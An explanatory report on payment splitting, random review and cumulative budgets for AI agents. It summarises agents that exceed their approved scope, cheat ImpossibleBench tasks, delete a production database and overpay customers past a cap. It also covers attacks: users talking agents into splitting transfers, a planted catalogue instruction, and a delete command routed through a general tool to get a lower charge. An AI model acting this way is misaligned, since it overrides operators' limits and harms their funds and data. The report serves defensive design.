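| One of $48,000 | 99.2% | 1.0 | 0.8% |
| 5 of $9,600 | 61.7% | 3.1 | 0.8% |
| 48 of $1,000 | 9.5% | 4.6 | 0.8% |
| 480 of $100 | 1.0% | 4.8 | 0.8% |

A small payment takes about as long to review as a large one, so splitting makes more work for the manager. But the expected number of reviews can never exceed *V* / *c*, which is 4.8 here.

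The rule still takes more of the manager's time than a threshold. With a $10,000 threshold, the manager spends ten hours a month reviewing the 40 payments above it. If those payments are $40,000 each and the other 960 are $1,000 each, the exponential rule with *c* at $10,000 takes about 33 hours, mostly on small payments. Raising *c* to $30,000 cuts this to about 15 hours, but the $48,000 then has a 20 percent chance of escaping review.

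The company could also keep compulsory approval above $10,000 and use random review only below it. Splitting an amount slightly above the threshold would then still reduce the chance of review. With *c* at $10,000, a single $12,000 payment always goes to the manager, but if it is split into two payments of $6,000, there is a 30 percent chance that neither is reviewed.

### Elections and nuclear material

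The exponential rule comes from *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes* (Rivest, 2007). An auditor checks electronic vote counts by recounting the paper ballots in some precincts, or voting districts. Someone who wants to change the result can falsify the counts in a few large precincts or many small ones. Rivest chose the rule so that falsifying the count in one large precinct would be as risky as falsifying the counts in two smaller ones with the same total number of votes.

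The auditor can set *c* to one third of the smallest fraud worth catching, which gives about a 95 percent chance of detecting a fraud of that size. A company that wanted the same chance of reviewing part of a split totaling $48,000 would set *c* at about $16,000.

Rivest tested the exponential rule on 640 Ohio precincts with 132 to 1,637 votes each, assuming a 1 percent margin of victory and an audit of 19 precincts. It had at least a 38 percent chance of detecting a fraud big enough to change the result. Choosing precincts with equal probability had an 18 percent chance, or 20 percent if the auditor recounted as many votes as under the exponential rule.

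The exponential rule is not always the best use of an auditor's time. In another of Rivest's examples, three precincts have 3, 4 and 5 votes, and a fraud must involve precincts with at least 8 votes in total. Any such fraud must include the largest precinct, so an auditor who always checks that precinct will always detect it. The exponential rule detects it 89 percent of the time with the same expected number of audits. This matters less for payments, because a splitter can create as many small payments as needed.

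Nuclear inspectors use nearly the same formula to decide how many containers to check for missing material. In an example from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspectors accept a 5 percent chance of missing the theft of 1,500 kg of uranium from a fuel factory. They check 470 of 12,000 containers that hold 20 kg each and 475 of 47,760 that hold 5 kg each, so they are about four times as likely to check a large container as a small one. For three different ways of taking the 1,500 kg from the factory's seven groups of containers, the chance of missing the theft was 4.4, 4.9 and 4.3 percent. A separate calculation that assumed the thief would choose the best possible strategy gave almost the same sample sizes.

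### Monetary-unit sampling

Financial auditors use a related method called monetary-unit sampling, in which they select individual dollars instead of payments. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022) explains that the auditor then examines the items that contain the selected dollars. Every dollar is equally likely to be selected, so larger payments are more likely to be in the sample.

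To draw the sample, an auditor can list the payments with a running total and select dollars at a fixed interval from a random starting point. In this invented example, the interval is $10,000 and the first selected dollar is number 6,200.

| Payment | Dollars it contains | Selected dollars |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 1 to 4,000 | None |
| $9,600 | 4,001 to 13,600 | 6,200 |
| $2,500 | 13,601 to 16,100 | None |
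| $12,000 | 16,101 to 28,100 | 16,200 and 26,200 |
| $1,900 | 28,101 to 30,000 | None |

A payment at least as large as the interval always contains a selected dollar. If an employee had split the $12,000 into twelve payments of $1,000 and they stayed together in the list, the auditor would examine two of them.

The auditor can also pick the dollars entirely at random. If the auditor picks *n* dollars from a total of *T*, a sum *V* escapes review with a probability of about exp(−*nV* / *T*). This is the exponential rule, with *c* equal to *T* / *n*, the average interval between selected dollars.

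Auditors mainly use the method to estimate how much of a recorded total is wrong. GAO's financial audit manual (2026) gives an example with a $300,000 interval. The auditor finds a $100 error in a $1,000 item, which is 10 percent, and assumes that 10 percent of the whole interval, or $30,000, is wrong. A $50,000 error in a $500,000 item counts only as $50,000, because an item larger than the interval is certain to be in the sample and does not represent any others.

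The method is best at finding recorded amounts that are too high. An item recorded at too low an amount has less chance of selection, and one missing from the records has none. In a split, however, the recorded amounts are usually correct. If the company received $9,600 of shelving and paid $9,600 for it, an auditor who checks only the amount finds no error. GAO allows auditors to use the same sample to check approvals if it contains at least 45 different transactions, but to detect a split they would also have to check whether each purchase was part of a larger one.

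Predictions about which payments are likely to be wrong can make sampling more efficient. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, developed a way to use such predictions, including those of AI systems, and still estimate the total error with a stated confidence. But if a program lowers the chance of review for ordinary-looking payments, an employee can gain by splitting a sum into ordinary-looking pieces. The company can avoid this by using the exponential rule's chance of review as a minimum and letting predictions only raise it.

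### From one piece to the rest

The exponential formula gives the chance that nobody reviews any piece, but a reviewer may look at one and see nothing wrong. Suppose the manager always questions a $48,000 invoice when reviewing it, but recognises a $1,000 invoice as part of a larger purchase only 5 percent of the time. By splitting the $48,000 into 48 invoices, the employee raises the chance of avoiding detection from 0.8 percent to about 80 percent.

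Nuclear inspectors have the same problem when their instruments can miss a small amount taken from each of many containers. In *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021) therefore search for how a thief could divide a theft so that inspectors are least likely to detect it. In their example of a uranium enrichment plant, which uses made-up but realistic figures, the chance of detection dropped to 11.2 percent when the thief took about 80 percent of the target amount from enriched uranium and the rest from depleted uranium.

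A manager who reviews a small invoice should therefore look up other payments to the same supplier and other orders by the same employee. IAASA similarly advises auditors that if the errors they find share a feature, such as a location or a period, they may decide to check every item with that feature, and should consider whether the errors were deliberate. The manager still has to work out which payments belong together, but can spend an hour on a selected invoice, which would be impractical for each of the 1,000 payments a month.

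### Reviewing before the money leaves

A sample drawn at the end of the month may deter the next split, but it comes too late to stop the $48,000 from being paid out. Software can instead draw the sample as invoices arrive and hold each selected invoice until the manager has checked it.

Some pieces may still go out before the first review. If that review exposes the split and stops the remaining payments, the average loss is less than *c*, however large the total. For five payments of $9,600 with *c* at $10,000, the average loss is about $5,900, but in 0.8 percent of cases the company would lose the full $48,000. An exact cumulative limit is better if the company cannot accept even a small chance of such a loss.

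The software must also review a selected invoice even if the employee withdraws it. Otherwise the employee could resubmit it under a new number in the hope that it would not be selected again, much as Ratzlaf cancelled purchases at banks that mentioned a report and went to other banks.

Random reports can also stop a series of payments too small to check one by one. Jarecki and Odlyzko's *An efficient micropayment system based on probabilistic polling* describes a system for online purchases that may cost less than a cent. Shops report each payment to the bank with a probability proportional to its amount. The bank can therefore expect the same number of reports whether a customer reaches the spending limit through a few large payments or many small ones. When the reports reach a set number, the bank tells the shops to stop selling to that customer.

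Suppose the bank expects 10 reports from a customer who spends exactly the limit, and acts when it has 15. Someone who keeps spending will on average have spent one and a half times the limit by then. An honest customer who spends the full limit in small payments has about an 8 percent chance of reaching 15 reports. The bank can reduce these false alarms by waiting for more reports, but then overspenders can spend more before it acts.

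The system also relies on shops to make the random draw honestly, and a shop colluding with the customer could send no reports. Jarecki and Odlyzko suggest that when a customer overspends, the bank should divide the available money among the shops in proportion to the reports each one sent, so a shop that sent none would get nothing.

### Secret and varying thresholds

Employees can work out a secret threshold from which of their ordinary purchases the manager asks about, so secrecy does not prevent them from keeping payments just below it. If they know that it is between zero and $20,000, they can try $10,000 first, then $5,000 if the manager asks about it or $15,000 if not, and keep halving the range. Eight purchases narrow it down to a range of less than $100. Most splitters would not need that precision, because once a $7,000 payment has gone through without a question, they can make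 more of the same size.

Changing the threshold makes evasion by splitting harder, but how much harder depends heavily on how often it changes. If software draws a new secret threshold for every payment from an exponential distribution with an average of $10,000, the chance that a payment of *x* exceeds its threshold is 1 − exp(−*x* / $10,000), which is the exponential rule in another form. If the software instead draws one threshold for the whole month, 48 payments of $1,000 all go unreviewed whenever that threshold is at least $1,000, which happens 90 percent of the time.

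The range of a random threshold also matters. If the threshold for each payment is a random amount between $5,000 and $15,000, an employee can still split $48,000 into ten payments of $4,800 and be sure that none goes to the manager.

Hidden rules may also be unfair. Staff who need approval above a certain amount have to know that amount, and a company could hardly punish someone for exceeding a limit it had never announced. Even if the threshold only decides which payments the manager looks at, the people who set up the software know it, while everyone else has to guess. Staff also cannot check whether the manager applies the same threshold to every department.

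Random review can work even when everyone knows the rule. Rivest assumes that the person committing the fraud knows every precinct's chance of an audit but not the result of the draw. A company could therefore publish its formula and the value of *c*, and release the random numbers after each draw so that staff can check that nobody hand-picked the targets. One employee's purchase may still be reviewed when a colleague's identical purchase is not, but both had the same chance of review.

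## How AI agents can reach large effects through small permitted actions

An AI agent that pays invoices can make 48 payments of $1,000 almost as easily as one of $48,000. An agent may split an action because somebody told it to, or because a limit blocks its goal. Agents can also exceed a limit without anyone intending it. The steps of a workflow may each be correct but together pass a limit, or many agents may respond to the same event at once, each within its own limit.

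Only an agent that divides an action to stay below a limit is doing what Ratzlaf did with his cashier's cheques. A workflow or a group of agents may pass a limit without any evasion, so looking for suspicious behaviour would not help.

### Agents that divide an action

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI models as agents in simulated financial businesses. In one scenario, the agent reviews international transfers and has to prevent structuring, but it also has a tool that divides a transfer into smaller ones. A user asks the agent to divide a large transfer into ten and gives a false reason. This attack always worked in the typical cases that the paper analysed.

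The user proposed the split and the designers of the test supplied the tool, so the result shows that a user can talk an agent into splitting. It does not show that an agent would think of splitting on its own. The models are also about a year old or older, and the average success rate across all the attacks in the test ranged from 6.7 percent for the most resistant model to 50 percent for the least. A check outside the model does not depend on the model's judgement. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told agents to divide a payment, and a check that took account of earlier transfers refused every attempt.

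An outsider can also misdirect an agent without its operator knowing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to ₹50,000 per order. One supplier's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and places forty orders at 20 percent above the market price before the monthly review. If every order were for the full ₹50,000, the company would spend ₹2 million, including about ₹333,000 in overpayment, without any order exceeding the limit. A cumulative limit of ₹200,000 a month would stop the agent after four such orders.

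An agent might also split a payment without being told to, if a limit kept it from finishing its task. It would resemble the employee who asks the plumber for two $6,000 invoices because approval takes three weeks. There does not seem to be a documented case of this from 2025 or 2026. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) collects 22 incidents in which agents exceeded, or tried to exceed, what their operators had approved. None of the entries describes an agent dividing an action to stay below a limit.

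This is weak evidence that it never happens. Bouke searched for terms such as "sandbox escape" and "unauthorized action", and included only events in which an agent caused or tried to cause an effect outside its approved scope. An agent that made five payments of $9,600 might not turn up in this search, because every payment was within its limit and nobody may have added them up.

The incidents show that agents often keep trying when the approved way is blocked. In six of the 22, the agent could not have completed its task within the approved limits, and in thirteen, according to the reports, the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help. In one OpenAI evaluation, agents improvised a message board. Bouke calculates from OpenAI's figures that they were about 47 times as likely to discuss a task that no model had solved as one that some model had.

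An agent may be much less likely to get around a limit if it can ask for help. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a test whose coding tasks an agent can pass only by cheating. On one group of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54 percent of the time, but only 9 percent when it could refer the task to a human. Faster approval should have a similar effect on an agent that has reached a spending limit, as it does on employees, but nobody seems to have tested this on agents.

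A known spending incident from 2025 was much simpler because it involved a single purchase. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent to compare grocery prices, and it reportedly bought $31.43 of groceries without the user's consent. That amount would have been below nearly any spending threshold.

### Correct steps that break a rule together

In *Compositional Policy Violations*, Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues describe workflows in which each step follows its own rule, but the steps together break a rule for the whole workflow. One example is their purchasing agent, with its three purchases of $90. Another is an insurer that refers customers to a manager if their losses over the last five years exceed $250,000. The first document shows losses of $210,000, so the referral check passes and the software prepares an automatic quote. A second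 document then adds a $75,000 claim, bringing the losses to $285,000, but the check has already run, and the insurer issues the quote without a referral.

The two cases look alike but need different repairs:

| | Three purchases of $90 | Losses of $285,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for the whole | No more than $250 a day | A manager reviews losses above $250,000 |
| Existing check | Compares each purchase with $100 | Compares the losses known so far with $250,000 |
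| Result of repeating that check | Passes, because $90 is still below $100 | Fails, and the case goes to a manager |
| Repair | A running total, compared with $250 before each purchase | A second check just before the insurer issues the quote |

The purchasing agent's software checks each $90 purchase against the $100 limit and approves it every time, because it doesn't track the day's total. With a running total, the software would count $180 after two purchases and refuse the third. The insurer already applies the right rule to the right quantity, but does so too early.

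Kurady and colleagues accept that the insurer could run its check last if it had only one quantity to check, but point out that a workflow may have to check losses, premiums and exposure, each of which becomes final at a different step. They propose keeping the complete record of the workflow and recalculating every quantity from it before the insurer commits itself.

The original record matters because a workflow can also shrink a total. In a third example, an insurer sends any application with three or more material exceptions to a senior person. The software finds four, but one step resolves a conflict between two addresses, another removes a claim as a duplicate, and another judges a difference in floor area too small to matter. That leaves one exception, so nobody senior sees the application. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they rule out senior review, which none of the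 steps had the authority to do. Software that counts only the remaining exceptions would miss this, but a person who saw the original four could ask why three were removed.

Kurady and colleagues argue that no improvement in the accuracy of checks on single steps can detect such violations. This is true almost by definition, since a check that uses information about earlier steps is no longer a check on a single step. It is still useful to a company considering a more accurate checker when its present one lacks the necessary information. Three of the four authors give addresses at the company Runctrl and may have a commercial interest in the detector they propose. Kurady and colleagues support their case with worked examples and a design, but report no measurements of how often such violations occur or how many the detector would catch.

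### An experiment with five service agents

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) measured a case of this kind in *EAIR*. Five agents, with roles such as support and billing, deal in turn with one customer, played by an AI model, who wants compensation and does not mention earlier payments. Each agent may pay the customer once, and needs approval only above $20. The staff handbook caps compensation at $40 per customer per quarter and forbids splitting, but no software enforces the cap.

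Ma and colleagues ran this experiment with ten models, six times each. Total compensation exceeded the $40 cap in 48 of the 60 runs. In 47 of those, at least two agents had paid and no single payment was above $20. The best model exceeded the cap in two of its six runs, and several others exceeded it in all six.

In about two-thirds of the 48 runs, the agent whose payment broke the cap could already see the sum of earlier payments. Only six had searched the handbook, and only one mentioned the cap. In one run, the customer had already received exactly $40. The billing agent read that figure and paid another $10, and the next agent read $50 and paid $15. A running total is therefore of little use unless something compares it with the limit and can refuse the payment.

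The experiment's design encouraged overspending. Looking up earlier payments took six simulated minutes, while agents had targets of six to ten minutes for a whole case, and paying the customer directly raised the satisfaction score by which some agents were judged. The fact that 48 of 60 runs exceeded the cap therefore doesn't show how often this would happen in a real company. But many companies judge service staff on speed and satisfaction, and milder pressure reduced overspending only modestly, with 22 of 30 runs exceeding the cap compared with 26 of 30 under strong pressure. After an AI agent revised the workflow's controls, none of 20 new runs with one of the models went above $40.

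### Many agents at once

Suppose the company has 40 branches, each with a purchasing agent that may spend $10,000 a day. A supplier announces a one-day discount on shelving, and every agent orders $9,000 worth. Each order may make sense for its branch, but the company has spent $360,000 in a few seconds, perhaps more than it has in its account. This can happen without any agent splitting an order or having any information about the other agents.

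*SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between AI agents, likewise finds that a series of valid payments can exceed what the owner intended.

A shared budget solves this only if the software handles simultaneous requests correctly. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overspent, mostly on fees for running the AI models. Eleven of these cases involve an agent that hands work to several others, which draw on the same budget at the same time. When Khan reproduced this fault, the agents overspent in all 30 trials, but they never overspent with any of three correctly written versions of the budget.

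These were accidents, not attempts to evade a limit. Khan found them in public bug reports, which cannot show how common such accidents are. The figure of eleven is also approximate, because the two people who sorted the cases by cause agreed only moderately.

### How small risks add up

Risk accumulates in the same way as money. Suppose each action by an agent has a small, independent chance *p* of causing harm, such as overwriting the wrong file. The chance of at least one harm in *n* actions follows the same formula as the chance that somebody notices one of the *n* pieces of a split:

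1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each action has a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm, 1,000 independent actions have about a 63 percent chance of causing harm at least once. An operator who accepts a 5 percent risk for the whole task could allow only 51 actions.

This assumes that the agent always carries on to the last action. In practice, it may finish the task or give up first. Bouke's model allows for this by treating these endings as competitors. At each step, the agent finishes with probability *s*, stops safely with probability *g*, or causes an effect outside its approved scope with probability *e*. If a monitor can halt the agent, that adds a further probability *d*. With *h* as the sum of all four, and all of them constant, the chance of a harmful ending within *n* steps is:

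*F*(*n*) = (*e* / *h*) × (1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ)

The table compares the two formulas when the chance of harm is 0.001 per step. In the last column, the agent also has a 0.009 chance per step of finishing or stopping, so *h* is 0.01.

| Maximum steps | Agent always continues | Agent may finish or stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% |

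The risk in the last column levels off at *e* / *h*, or 10 percent, because nearly every run has ended by then and one ending in ten is harmful. If the operator will accept a risk of at most *ε*, and *ε* is below *e* / *h*, the largest number of steps to allow is:

*n* = ⌊ln(1 − *εh* / *e*) / ln(1 − *h*)⌋

For a 5 percent risk, this gives 68 steps. An operator who accepts 10 percent or more needs no limit on steps at all.

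The result depends heavily on how readily the agent stops. If it cannot finish the task (*s* is zero) and gives up only once in 10,000 steps, the risk over 1,000 steps is back to about 61 percent. The probabilities may also change during a run, for example if an agent takes more chances as its steps run out. The formula for the largest number of steps would then no longer hold. Operators would have to estimate these figures from their own logs, because none of the 102 published evaluations that Bouke examined reported all the figures required for the model.

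Risk grows with the number of agents. If each of *N* independent agents has a chance *F* of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *F*)ᴺ. For 100 agents with a 1 percent chance each, this is again about 63 percent. Copies of one model, however, are unlikely to be independent. If they all made the same mistake in the same situation, the chance of any harm would stay at 1 percent, but all 100 would cause harm at once.

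### How agents differ from human splitters

An agent can split a payment into many smaller ones at almost no cost. At five cents per payment, dividing $48,000 into 480 payments of $100 would add about $24. Small charges can also add up without any intent to split. Khan describes an agent that repeats a failed request costing a few cents until the bill reaches thousands of dollars.

An operator can also start another copy of an agent, with its own budget, in seconds, whereas an employee has to register another supplier to gain a fresh allowance.

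An agent has no savings to lose and cannot go to prison, so criminal penalties can deter only the people behind it. Prosecutors could charge someone who used an agent to structure cash transactions. But if the agent split the transactions without being asked, prosecutors would struggle to prove that any person had acted to evade a report. Random review is also a weaker deterrent for the same reason. An employee facing a 62 percent chance of review on each $9,600 payment may decide not to try, while an agent may continue until a review stops it. The review still limits the loss if it happens before the money leaves.

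In other ways, agents should be easier to control. Ratzlaf could walk to the next bank, but an agent can pay only through the accounts and tools it can reach, and software can record everything it does with them. But this advantage depends on the operator knowing what the agent can reach. In 19 of Bouke's 22 incidents, the agent had open internet access from an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

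Many of an agent's actions have no amount, which is their most awkward difference from payments. Two payments of $9,600 add up to $19,200, but a deleted record and a changed password have no total. In one incident on Bouke's list, an agent deleted a company's production database in July 2025, and no spending limit would have counted that loss. A limit on the number of deletions would be better than nothing, but deleting 1,000 duplicate records may do no harm, while deleting one record may destroy the only copy of a contract.

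Some actions are harmful only in combination. *AgentHazard* (2026) contains 2,653 test cases for agents that operate computers, built from plausible steps such as inspecting files, editing code and running commands, where the harm often becomes apparent only from the whole sequence. Permissions work like this too. An agent might give a contractor's account access to the payroll files on Monday, then let that account send files outside the company on Thursday. Each permission could be routine, and a limit of five new permissions a week would allow both, but together they let the contractor send everyone's salary details outside the company.

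## Cumulative budgets for AI agents, checked before each action

Software outside the model enforces a cumulative budget by assigning an amount to each of an AI agent's actions before it happens and refusing the action if that amount would push the running total over the budget.

The software has to be outside the model because agents do not reliably keep to a limit themselves. The five service agents in the experiment often paid a customer more than the handbook allowed, even when they could see the earlier payments. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes training agents to stay within limits on steps, calls to other software and tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), while telling them how much of each limit remained. Before this training, the larger of two models kept within its token limits in fewer than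 half of its runs. Training raised compliance, but no method achieved full compliance for every limit and setting.

### Reserve, confirm, cancel

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a budget for organisations that run many agents at once. The software keeps a balance for each agent, for the workflow the agent is part of, and for the owner on whose behalf all the agents act. When an agent requests an action, the software identifies its type and looks up the charge for that type. The charge represents the loss the owner could be left with after cancelling orders, claiming refunds and so on.

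The software then checks all three balances. If the charge fits within every budget, the software reserves it on all of them in one indivisible step. Otherwise, the software refuses the action or passes it to a person. Once the action has gone through, the software counts the reserved charge as spent. If the action does not go through, the software cancels the reservation, and the allowance becomes available again.

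The table follows an agent with a budget of $10,000 a day, where the charge is simply the amount of the payment.

| Event | Reserved | Spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent requests a $6,000 payment | $6,000 | $0 | Software reserves the charge |
| Agent requests a $5,000 payment | $6,000 | $0 | Refused, because the total would be $11,000 |
| Bank reports that it has paid the $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 | Software confirms the charge |
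| Agent requests a $4,000 payment | $4,000 | $6,000 | Software reserves the charge |
| Supplier cancels the $4,000 order before payment | $0 | $6,000 | Software cancels the reservation |

Without the reservation, the software would have allowed the $5,000 payment.

The owner's balance limits the combined spending of agents that each stay within their own budgets. If the company with 40 branch agents that each order $9,000 of shelving had a shared daily budget of $100,000, the software would approve the first eleven orders to arrive, worth $99,000, and refuse the other 29. The approved orders may not come from the branches that need shelving most.

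*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a similar design in which the agent never receives the password to the payment system or database. After reserving a charge, the software issues a signed permit for that exact action. If the relevant data change after the software sets the charge, the permit becomes invalid and the software must price the action again.

### Why the charges cannot exceed the budget

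Take one balance with a budget of *B*. Let *R* be the total of the reserved charges and *S* the total of the spent ones. The claim is that the following always holds:

*R* + *S* ≤ *B*

It holds at the start, when *R* and *S* are both zero. Suppose it holds before some operation. There are three possibilities:

- **Reserve.** The software adds a charge *c* to *R* only if *R* + *S* + *c* ≤ *B*, so the claim still holds afterwards.
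- **Confirm.** The software moves *c* from *R* to *S*, which leaves the sum unchanged.
- **Cancel.** The software subtracts *c* from *R*, which lowers the sum.

The software finishes each operation before it starts the next, so by induction the claim holds after any number of operations. Every action the agent has carried out has its charge in either *R* or *S*, so these charges cannot total more than *B*. The same argument applies separately to the workflow's and the owner's balances. The argument covers one budget period, and if the allowance renews, the total over several periods can be correspondingly larger.

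Neither the number of actions nor the number of agents appears in the proof, so 48 payments are as safe as one. But the proof relies on several assumptions:

- The agent has no way to act except through the software.
- The software knows which agent, workflow and owner each action belongs to.
- Every server uses the same up-to-date balances.
- A repeated message has no further effect. If the software subtracted a cancelled charge twice, *R* would be too low.
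- The software cancels a reservation only when the action can no longer happen. If a reservation expired after an hour and the bank paid in the second hour, the payment would go uncounted.
- The charges come from a trusted source, never from the agent, and are never negative.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler state the assumptions about identity, shared balances, repeated messages and trusted charges. Chen's companion paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), also requires the software to update the total before it evaluates the next action. It sets negative charges to zero, so an agent cannot earn extra allowance by reducing risk.

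### Charges that fall when an action is split

The proof shows only that the total charge stays within the budget, however each action is charged. Splitting still works if small actions carry no charge. Chen tested this with a customer service agent that had a budget of 500. The software refused a $500 refund because its charge was 675. But coupons of up to $50 carried no charge, so ten of them gave away the same $500 without adding to the total, and the proof still held.

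Chen then based the charge on the total value *E* that one customer had received within a moving window:

charge = 1.5 × (*E* − 50), or zero if *E* is below 50

The charge for ten coupons is now 675, the same as for the refund. If the software adds up the charge one coupon at a time, the first seven come to 450, which fits within the budget, and it rejects the eighth. Chen's version calculates the charge for the whole group before approving any coupons, so a request for all ten fails. An agent that requests one at a time could still give out seven, but their total value of $350 is no more than it could have refunded in a single payment.

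Because the total covers only one customer, ten customers could each receive a free $50 coupon. The owner needs another balance that covers all customers to limit the combined amount.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The cumulative budget is a small example of an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out in 2024. The approach combines a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification if the world model is correct.

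For a cumulative budget, the world model is the list of charges, which predicts how much the owner could lose from each action. The specification is the limit on the total. The verifier is the software that adds each charge to the total and compares the result with the limit.

The verifier's work is simple enough for a short proof and does not require anyone to understand the AI model. Almost all the difficulty is in the world model. The amount of a payment is known exactly, but the loss from a purchase depends on whether the supplier accepts returns, whether someone else will buy the goods, and how prices have changed since.

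### A simulation with 50 purchasing agents

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a company that runs 50 purchasing agents and can tolerate losses of $250,000 in a trading day. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it orders. A typical order is about $15,000, and the company can recover 75 percent of an order's value on average, losing the other 25 percent.

The simulated day has 1,000 time steps. For 50 of them, an alert about rising prices makes every agent 100 times as likely to place an order. At the stated rates, the agents would propose about 125 orders during the alert and about 24 during the rest of the day.

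Each order counts against the budget at 52 percent of its value, because the loss is no higher than that in 95 percent of cases. A $10,000 order therefore uses $5,200 of the budget, although the average loss is $2,500.

Losses exceeded the $250,000 tolerance in all 300 runs that had only the limits on single orders. They never exceeded it with a cumulative budget of $250,000, which puts the chance of an overrun below 1.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. The table gives losses as multiples of the tolerance.

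| Control | Losses relative to tolerance |
|---|---|
| Limits on single orders, 10 agents | Within tolerance |
| Limits on single orders, 50 agents | 2.4 |
| Limits on single orders, 200 agents | 9.7 |
| Limits on single orders, 1,000 agents | 48 |
| Cumulative budget, 10 to 1,000 agents | About 0.48 |
| Circuit breaker that learns of losses at once | 1.03 |
| Circuit breaker that learns of losses 50 steps late | 2.2 |

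The 48 follows from the setup, because 1,000 agents are 20 times as many as 50, and 20 times 2.4 is 48. The tolerance stayed at $250,000 while the number of agents grew, so the result mainly shows how quickly limits on single orders become useless if a company adds agents and changes nothing else. The 0.48 is also arithmetic, because when the budget is full, the charges are 52 percent of the orders' value and the average losses are 25 percent, and 25 divided by 52 is 0.48.

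The circuit breaker stops all the agents once observed losses reach $250,000. It works almost as well as the budget if losses are reported immediately. If the reports are delayed as long as the alert is, it does little better than having no overall limit, because the agents have already placed the orders. The budget has the advantage of needing only the charge, which is known in advance.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tested splitting by having colluding agents try to move $1.5 million in orders that were each below the per-order limit. With only the per-order limits in place, the whole amount went through and losses reached 3.9 times the tolerance. The cumulative budget held the total to $459,000, however finely the agents divided the money. At 52 percent, the charges on $459,000 come to about $239,000, just within the budget.

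The company would still have sent out $459,000, nearly twice its tolerance, and its losses would stay within $250,000 only if it recovered most of the money. It may be able to recover money from ordinary suppliers, but is unlikely to recover it from a thief. A transfer with no prospect of recovery should carry a charge equal to its full value, so that no more than $250,000 could go out. In a further test, which limited each agent to 5 percent of the company's budget, the amount the attackers moved fell to $200,000.

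### What the budget costs in ordinary work

All the routine orders before the price alert fit within the budget, but only 14 percent of the orders during the alert did. Some of the refused orders may have been sensible, since prices were about to rise. Once orders during the alert had used up the budget, even routine orders had to wait for the next day's allowance.

Halving the budget still let 93 percent of routine orders through. Doubling it let agents buy more during the alert, but losses exceeded the tolerance in up to 33 percent of runs. Charges that use up a $500,000 budget correspond to an average loss of about $240,000, so any run with slightly worse luck than average exceeds the tolerance.

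Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tried two ways to keep ordinary work going. When one workflow misbehaved in a shared budget, another completed only 48 percent of its work. Limiting the misbehaving workflow to 60 percent of the budget raised that to 89 percent. The second was to let a supervisor approve up to 50 extra actions in each budget period. This allowed 93 percent of orders after the alert and added $75,000 of exposure, recorded as approved by the supervisor.

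When attackers spread their transfers over three budget periods, 72 percent of the amount went through. A single limit of 1.5 times the tolerance across all three periods either blocked ordinary work or had no effect.

Budgeting for actions by their likely loss is worth the extra effort. On a mix of refundable and non-refundable payments, a budget based on likely loss let through 1.8 times as much value as a limit on the payments' full amounts. The ratio fell to 1.2 when the types of payment were more alike.

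### When the charges are wrong

If somebody mistakenly enters a charge of $100 for every $10,000 payment, software with a budget of $250,000 would approve 2,500 payments totaling $25 million. The proof would still be correct, because it guarantees only that the declared charges stay within the budget. Whether the real losses also stay within it depends on how well the charges predict them.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler introduced several errors into the charges:

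| Error | Runs in which losses exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Charges are half what they should be | 32% |
| Colluding agents' final transfers are labelled as refundable | 77% |
| The company recovers only 25 percent of orders' value during the alert, instead of 75 percent | 59% |
| The same drop in recovery, but the software raises the charges after five time steps | 39% |

Halving the charges has almost the same effect as doubling the budget, and nobody may notice at first because the reported total is within the limit. Charges that are too high are easier to spot. At four times the correct level, only 5 percent of the proposed value went through, and staff in a real company would soon complain. It is therefore safer to set uncertain charges too high and lower them as evidence comes in.

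When final transfers were labelled as refundable, $1.0 million got through the budget check. To prevent this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose that the software determine an action's type from the tool, the service it contacts and the eventual receipt. If the software cannot identify the type, it would charge the budget the highest amount that could apply.

Chen found a similar gap in a database test. Deleting a table was normally charged at 1,000, above the budget of 500. But when the agent sent the same command as text through a general-purpose tool, the software treated it as an ordinary outside commitment, charged 230 and let it run. The fix was to read the command inside the message before setting the charge. This works only for commands the software is set up to recognise.

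**Correlated losses.** Charging 52 percent for each order was reasonable on a normal day. During the alert, however, the event that prompted the orders also cut the company's average recovery to 25 percent, which raised the average loss to 75 percent. If agents used the whole budget under these conditions, the average loss would be about $361,000.

The software could raise its charges when it detects such an event, but it would have to do so quickly. At the simulation's rates, the agents could fill an empty budget in roughly a dozen time steps. Raising the charges after five steps still left overruns in 39 percent of runs, and raising them after ten was no better than never raising them.

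Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded runs from τ-bench and AgentDojo, two public tests of agents, to see whether real agents act alike. In τ-bench, agents with the same task tended to take the same outside actions. The AgentDojo result is more useful because the agents had different tasks but read the same planted instruction, which led 84 percent of them, on average, to take the same outside action. This is good evidence that a shared event can make many agents act at once, but not of how often the losses from those actions rise together, which also depends on suppliers and markets.

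### What it would take to limit real losses

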